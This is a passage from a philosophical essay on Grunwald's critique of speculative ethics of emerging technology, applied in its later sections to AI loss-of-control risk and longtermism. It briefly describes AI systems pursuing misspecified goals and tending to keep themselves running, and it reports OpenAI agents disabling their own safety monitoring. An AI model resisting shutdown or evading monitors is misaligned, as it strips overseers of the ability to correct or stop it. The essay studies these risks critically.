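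When Frigo asked whether the scheme was specific to nanotechnology, Grunwald replied that it applies to all groundbreaking developments at an early stage. He named human enhancement, synthetic biology, climate engineering and care robots as fields where philosophical questions had again dominated the first debates. For care robots, one such question was what good care would be if machines took part in it.

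de Jong (2025), in *Ethics Readiness of Technology*, makes a similar proposal in more detail. She builds on a scale of nine "technology readiness levels", which NASA invented to rate how close a technology is to use. At levels 1 to 3 she recommends studying the meanings people attach to the technology. From level 4 ethicists can increasingly study its outcomes, and at levels 7 to 9 outcomes become the main subject. She treats the scale as a rule of thumb and allows exceptions if someone argues for them.

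However, some conceptual questions remain as a technology matures. Johnson and Romanis discuss brain organoids, small brain-like structures that researchers already grow from stem cells. Whether an organoid could be conscious is a question for the philosophy of mind, so some definitions of bioethics might exclude it. But the answer may affect how a laboratory should treat its organoids, which it has to decide now.

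Grunwald is right that the dilemma does not hold for every technology, but the middle stages dissolve it only if a technology's effects become visible early enough. As a simplified illustration (not Grunwald's own model), let *k* be the share of the relevant knowledge that people have, *c* the share of their original control that they still have, and *k* × *c* the value of early warning. If knowledge rises steadily from 0 to 1 while control falls steadily from 1 to 0, this value peaks halfway, at ¼. If people gain the knowledge only when they have lost almost all control, the value stays close to zero throughout. The refrigerant gases that damaged the ozone layer came close to this second pattern.

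### If/then chains

Grunwald makes conditionals the model of good advice, despite Nordmann's attack on if-and-then arguments. He tells Frigo that the results of technology assessment are complex sets of if/then chains, and that their quality depends on the connection between the "if" and the "then". The premises can be factual or normative, and assessors have to disclose all of them.

Suppose assessors conclude that an early ban on new petrol cars is the best available option if batteries keep getting cheaper, most drivers can charge a car at home, and clean air matters more than cheap motoring. The assessors must show that this conclusion follows from the premises, but they have no mandate to declare that the premises hold. A critic of the ban can reject the value judgement about clean air or produce evidence that most drivers have nowhere to charge a car.

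The arguments Nordmann attacked are also conditional, but the people making them come to treat the "if" as fact. Disclosing the premises is a remedy for this. Grunwald adds that hidden premises lead to misunderstanding, ideology and dubious compromises, and that people can only criticise an assumption they can see.

But disclosing a premise doesn't make it more likely to be true. If a conclusion depends on five independent conditions, each 80 per cent likely, all five hold only about a third of the time. A reader who finds every step plausible can easily miss this. Disclosure also doesn't answer the complaint about scarce attention, because an ethicist could state every premise of an argument about immortality and still be neglecting subjects that matter more.

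### Brey's case for forecasting

The philosopher Philip Brey thinks ethicists can do better than explore possible futures. In *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies*, Brey (2012) agrees that speculation about technology has often been badly wrong and can lead ethicists to irrelevant issues. But he also wants ethicists to have something to say before the products arrive. He proposes systematic forecasting, which can use expert surveys, statistical trends, simulations and scenarios. He thinks the results can help steer research and development away from undesirable outcomes.

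Brey distinguishes two ways of doing ethics early in a technology's development. The cautious way, which he calls the generic approach, is to consider only features that nearly every version of the technology will share. The other is to forecast particular devices and uses, such as nanoparticles that carry drugs to a chosen place in the body, and examine the issues they would raise. Brey prefers forecasting, to the extent that it can be reliable, because it reveals more issues.

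Grunwald would dispute whether that condition holds. He told Frigo that reliable knowledge of consequences is not available at early stages, and that reasoning from consequences usually does not work then. Better methods may help somewhat. ETICA, a project on emerging information technologies that Brey reviews, drew on many futures studies, expecting that combining them would reduce the effect of their separate biases. This works if the studies err in different directions, but less well if their authors have all absorbed the same vision, which was a real risk in nanotechnology.

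Brey also reviews a method that addresses Nordmann's worry about changing values. Marianne Boenink and colleagues write scenarios in which moral views change along with the technology. One scenario follows medical experiments on humans in the Netherlands from 2010 to 2030. Brey objects that the method predicts which controversies people will have and how they will settle them, whereas an ethicist should ask which issues deserve attention and what the right answers are.

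The generic approach is a bigger problem for Grunwald than the forecasts are. Brey's example is nuclear energy. While engineers were still developing it, people already knew that any version would leave radioactive waste. A government could have acted on this early knowledge by paying for research on storage. So a technology can be new while some of its consequences are already known. Grunwald can accept this, because his 2010 article ties the kind of reflection to the validity of the available knowledge. The three stages are then only a rough guide to what people know.

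In *The ethics of doing human enhancement ethics*, Rueda (2023) quotes Grunwald's remark that much of the enhancement debate "can truly be called pure speculation". Rueda partly agrees. He thinks speculative arguments serve theory better than policy, and for practical and regulatory questions he recommends anticipatory ethics, which combines ethical analysis with foresight.

One of Rueda's own thought experiments nevertheless raises a doubt about Grunwald's "never". Some philosophers had proposed moral enhancement as a way to fight climate change. Rueda imagines an extremely cheap and completely safe pill that makes people behave far more morally than they do now, and argues that even a programme using this pill would face severe problems of implementation and collective action. The pill is pure speculation, but the argument gives a government a reason not to count on moral enhancement in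 its climate policy, because Rueda grants the technology's promoters everything they hope for and relies on what we know about cooperation today.

### Decisions that cannot wait

A parliament has to vote on research budgets and safety rules long before the late stage, and if it postpones the vote, the existing policy continues. Telling its members that reflection cannot yet guide particular decisions leaves them to decide without guidance. This objection has some force against Grunwald, whose office advises members of parliament.

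Grunwald has a partial answer, which is that many early decisions are about the present. Legislators can fund research into the toxicity of particles, or refuse to fund a programme whose promises prove unfounded under vision assessment, without knowing what nanotechnology will look like in thirty years. Explorative work can inform both choices, though it is less helpful in deciding how much money a promising but uncertain field should get.

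Grunwald also recalls that assessors experimented with precautionary thinking during the nanotechnology debate. Precaution means acting against a possible harm before the evidence is complete, so it is hard to place on either side of a strict line between applied ethics and exploration. In the interview, Grunwald says that the more speculative the consequences are, the less they can guide political action. That is easier to defend than saying they can "never" guide it, but it allows some practical guidance even from weak knowledge.

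de Jong discusses a case where early action seems justified. A large quantum computer could break much of the encryption that protects digital data. In 2025 she still placed quantum computing at the lowest readiness levels, but public bodies were already preparing to switch to encryption that such machines could not break. She thinks the severity of a possible breach may justify studying outcomes this early, on condition that the expectations about the technology are realistic and well supported.

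The case is unusual because the uncertainty is mostly about the "if". Nobody can be sure when a sufficiently large machine will exist, but specialists understand quite well what it would do to current codes, and they have a countermeasure to work on. People who first thought about human enhancement had neither advantage. They did not know whether the techniques would work, and they knew even less about how a society would use them.

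## What the critique implies for AI existential risk and longtermism

Advanced artificial intelligence is a harder case than the quantum computer because people disagree about whether it could escape human control and what would happen if it did. Some of the field's best-known researchers regard loss of control as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential.

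Grunwald touches on this fear in his 2026 interview, and colleagues at his institute have studied it at length. In his comments on AI, both in that interview and to the press in 2023, he does not discuss longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, so readers have to infer how his position applies to it.

### What Grunwald says about AI

Grunwald and Frigo record an exchange in which Frigo asked what it means to be a human thinker in a world "dominated by AI". Grunwald rejected the premise, replying that AI calculates but has neither a will nor intentions, so its dominance is something people assign to it. If officials accept a system's results without thinking for themselves, they have given up their power to decide. Grunwald therefore regards people as guilty of failing to shape the technology, not as its victims.

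Grunwald also thinks that fear of an AI takeover distracts people from the companies, in Silicon Valley and elsewhere, that build AI to open markets and beat competitors. He calls it the ultimate victory of technological determinism when people blame "the AI" and forget these companies.

Grunwald's third concern is that careful assessment takes time, while digital technology keeps shortening the innovation cycle. If this continues, he says, assessment might always come too late, though he adds that this is not a prediction. His answer to the Collingridge dilemma relies on a middle stage long enough to study the technology, so admitting this possibility weakens that answer. The possibility is also a reason to slow AI development, which some people who fear an AI takeover want too.

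The remark about will answers those people less well than it seems to. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) separates two routes to catastrophe. In the first, people misuse AI, for instance to create lethal pathogens, and the machine needs no aims of its own. In the second, designers fail to specify exactly what they want, and a capable system pursues the wrong goal. Such a system would probably tend to keep itself running, because it cannot reach any goal once it is switched off. Neither route requires a will in Grunwald's sense. A chess program has no desires, yet it moves its queen out of danger because losing the queen makes winning less likely.

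### The Ethics Council's report

Grunwald belonged to the working group that drafted the German Ethics Council's *Humans and Machines* (2023), a report requested by the president of the Bundestag. The report asks whether handing tasks to machines increases or reduces people's ability to act on their own reasons and take responsibility for what they do. It considers this question in medicine, schools, public communication and public administration.

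In Helmholtz's *KIT Expert on Current Topic of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Grunwald called for ethical care with each application instead of utopian expectations or fear of humanity's demise. He worried that automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's recommendation more than human judgement, could gradually lead to a loss of autonomy. People could thus lose control without machines turning against them.

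The council distinguishes three kinds of AI. Narrow AI performs specific tasks in one domain, and broad AI works across many. Strong AI would go beyond even a perfect simulation of human thinking by having mental states, insight and emotions. The council doubts, in the full German text of Deutscher Ethikrat's *Mensch und Maschine*, that even complex machines could ever match human reason, which it considers inseparable from having a body and living in a culture.

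This doubt is about strong AI, but the argument that people could lose control of AI requires only broad AI that plans well. The council accepts that machines may carry out complex operations that change the world, but denies that they do so intentionally and concludes that responsibility stays with the people behind them. That helps a court assign liability, but a system that nobody can stop is dangerous whether or not it has intentions.

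The council also recommends that developers of widely used or high-impact technologies consider long-term consequences and possible misuse from the start of planning, although it admits that effects across several sectors are hard to anticipate.

### Does AI only extend past patterns?

Grunwald told Frigo that AI can support technology assessment but cannot do it. One of his reasons is that AI can only extend the patterns in old data, while people can also think against the data. The council makes a similar point about discrimination, where it is well founded because a system trained on past decisions can carry old injustices into new ones.

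However, the claim is hard to reconcile with the mathematics of 2026 if it is meant as a general limit on AI. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours ("Why would you ruin your career?", September 2026). Their computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Credit for the method is disputed, so the agents may have built on other people's work.

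GeekRadar ("OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere", December 2026) reported that an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture that month, a major open problem about the shapes of spaces. Even if the model recombined techniques from existing mathematics, human mathematicians do that too, and if "past patterns" covers a proof of this kind, it covers most human thought.

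Grunwald's narrower point about technology assessment holds up better. Nobody can yet check a forecast of how people will live with a technology in 2060 the way a computer can check a proof. A model also can't consult citizens whom nobody has asked yet; as Grunwald says, it can only simulate their participation. These limits offer little reassurance about loss of control, though, because a system that evaded its overseers would have to find new ways around obstacles, which is closer to proving theorems than to forecasting social change. The proofs are evidence of that ability, but not of a tendency to use it against people.

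### The ITAS study of uncontrollable AI

Researchers at ITAS, Grunwald's institute, took up the question directly in *Uncontrollable artificial intelligence*, a project funded by the Federal Ministry of Education and Research that ran from 2024 to 2025. Reinhard Heil led the project and Grunwald was not on the team, so the findings are not his. The researchers planned a literature review, interviews with experts and a Delphi survey, in which experts answer questions over several rounds and can revise their views in between. The project's publication list includes the review but no survey results.

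Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) published the review as *AI going rogue?* In September 2024 they searched two large databases of academic literature and found 233 entries. They removed 45 duplicates, 78 papers after screening the abstracts, and 29 more after closer reading, which left 81. At least two of the three reviewers read each paper. They recorded its definition of AI, its treatment of time and probability, and the material and social conditions it considered. The approach is close to vision assessment, and the review quotes Nordmann on the foreshortened conditional.

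Many of the papers treated AI as a rival to human beings. A considerable share linked loss of control to consciousness, sentience or autonomy, often assuming, without showing how, that machines would acquire these. Probability calculations were very common. One philosopher argued that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2100, and another author put the chance of human-level AI within a few years at 5 per cent. Bareis and colleagues think such figures make the papers seem more precise than they are and put pressure on readers to act.

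Their most useful finding is that almost no paper discussed the chips, investment, infrastructure and politics on which AI depends. An AI system runs on hardware that somebody owns and supplies with electricity, so anyone who argues that AI could take over has to explain why the owners could not shut it down. The review ends with questions for readers to ask about such arguments, such as whether the author slides from discussing AI to discussing "artificial general intelligence", or stands to gain from the attention.

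Bareis and colleagues conclude that these futures are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible developments that policymakers must prioritise. Their method cannot support a conclusion this strong, because a review of 81 papers can show that the papers' arguments are weak but not how likely these futures are. The sample is also a poor guide to the best arguments. The reviewers note that most of the debate takes place outside peer-reviewed journals, and they kept only papers that focus mainly on existential risk. That rule could easily exclude an experiment on whether a model deceives its overseers.

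Like Grunwald, they worry that talk of uncontrollable AI serves the companies that build it. But their own account includes a counterexample, the Californian bill SB 1047, which the Center for AI Safety helped to draft. The bill was framed around catastrophic risk and would have made large AI companies legally liable, but the governor vetoed it. Its supporters wanted to hold companies responsible because they feared loss of control.

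### The longtermist argument

The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill have made the best-known case for strong longtermism, the view that effects on the long-run future matter most in today's most important decisions. If humanity survives, far more people may live in the future than are alive now, and Greaves and MacAskill see no reason to give a life less weight because it comes later. Some events, above all extinction, would have permanent effects. An action that slightly lowers the risk of extinction can therefore do more expected good than one that is certain to help many people now.

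A sum with invented figures illustrates this. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that AI kills all 8 billion people alive. The expected number of deaths is the probability multiplied by the number of victims:

1/1,000,000 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000.

Now suppose 100 trillion people would live later if humanity survived. The same small chance then adds 100 million lives to the expected loss. The next table shows the same calculation for a larger and a smaller probability.

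| Assumed chance of extinction | Expected deaths among 8 billion people now alive | Expected loss among 100 trillion future people |
|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 8 million | 100 billion |
| One in a million | 8,000 | 100 million |
| One in a billion | 8 | 100,000 |

Grunwald's critique applies to the probabilities in the first column, not to the multiplication. He would ask what knowledge and assumptions went into "one in a million", since there are no past AI takeovers from which to calculate a frequency. If an estimate could be wrong by a factor of a thousand in either direction, so could every result derived from it.

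Longtermists can answer that even the bottom row contains 100,000 future lives. Mannino, Althaus and colleagues (2015) similarly held in the German discussion paper *Künstliche Intelligenz* that people should take such risks very seriously even if their probability were low. Doubts about the size of the probability are therefore not enough to defeat the argument.

The critique has more force against estimates of what a particular policy would achieve. Suppose a government hopes that strict rules will cut the risk from 1 in a million to 0.9 in a million. With 100 trillion future people, that would save 10 million expected lives. But if the rules drive research to less careful developers and raise the risk to 1.1 in a million, 10 million expected lives would be lost. If the government cannot tell which outcome is more likely, the size of the future doesn't help it decide. Grunwald's view that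 speculative consequences cannot guide particular decisions fits this case well.

Rejecting the multiplication would require a different, ethical argument. One author in the ITAS sample attempts one, calling it "utter folly" to think we have obligations about what happens a million years from now. Bareis and colleagues describe longtermists as holding that future lives are more valuable than present ones. This misstates the argument of Greaves and MacAskill, who count each life equally and base their conclusion on the number of lives. Grunwald himself is not hostile to future people, since he ranks sustainable development alongside democracy and human autonomy.

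### Is poor evidence a reason to expect safety?

People who fear losing control of AI can reply that poor evidence for a danger doesn't show that the danger is small. If an argument that AI will take over fails, we should return to the view we held before hearing it. Someone who concludes that AI is safe has also made a forecast, and needs to give reasons for it.

In *Künstliche Intelligenz außer Kontrolle?* ("Artificial Intelligence out of Control?"), an interview published in 2024, Heil and Karl von Wendt, a science-fiction author with a doctorate on AI, disagreed along these lines. Heil called loss of control still very speculative and said that technology assessors avoid concrete statements about the more distant future. Von Wendt feared that the critical phase could begin within the decade. Even if he was wrong, he said, people had to prepare or risk another nasty surprise like Covid-19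 and climate change. He too suspected that Elon Musk and Sam Altman might have business reasons for their warnings, but pointed out that scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had issued warnings as well. He wanted to debate the arguments rather than the motives.

The critics answer that the burden of proof lies with whoever makes the more surprising claim. The philosopher David Thorstad, whose work is in the ITAS sample, considers it an extraordinary claim that machine intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds ours by as much as ours exceeds that of mice. He says this claim needs extraordinary evidence, and he points to physical limits on hardware and falling research productivity. Bareis and colleagues add the argument from scarce attention. The reply about poor evidence would also protect any imagined disaster from criticism, so a parliament can't use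 it to decide which disasters to study first.

This answer works against disasters that we have no reason to expect beyond their being possible, but there are now further reasons to worry about AI. Von Wendt compares controlling AI to hiring a builder. The client may fail to explain what she wants, the builder may have other interests, and faults may appear only years later. He expects these problems to be worse with AI because we understand it less well than we understand people and can't take it to court. Thorstad's objection also applies mainly to the intelligence explosion, and a system might escape control without being so much more intelligent than us.

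If the evidence ever supported a 1 per cent probability of human extinction, the expected deaths among people now alive would be 80 million. That would make the risk a political priority without the longtermist step of multiplying by the number of future lives.

### AI on Grunwald's scale

In his interview answers on AI, Grunwald does not apply his scale of early, middle and late stages to these claims, but it is fairly clear where they would fall on it.

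Misconduct by AI agents already in use belongs at the late end, where ethics can guide decisions. OpenAI has disclosed cases in which its agents weakened the company's safety monitoring, as ABC News (October 2026) reported in "OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring". Investigators can examine these cases, and regulators can decide what access an agent should have, who must monitor it and who pays for any damage.

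A future loss of control lies between the early and middle stages, and it has moved closer to the middle. In 2024 von Wendt conceded that systems such as GPT-4 did not make long-term plans and follow them systematically. In 2026 the agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem worked on it for more than three days. His premise that AI systems can pursue long-term plans is therefore now largely a matter of observation. Other premises remain speculative, especially that a system could defeat every attempt to stop it. On Grunwald's principles, assessors could now advise on tests, monitoring and emergency shutdown, but they should still be wary of anyone who offers a date or an exact probability for a takeover.

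The value of the very distant future is at the early end. Philosophers don't need a forecast to discuss whether a life in a million years matters as much as one today, because that is a conceptual and moral question. Estimates of how many people will live then, and of what today's policies will do for them, are close to pure speculation. Longtermists can avoid some of this difficulty by concentrating on extinction, which would prevent future people's lives whatever those people would be like. But they then need evidence about this century's risks and about which policies reduce them, just like everyone else who wants to prevent a catastrophe.
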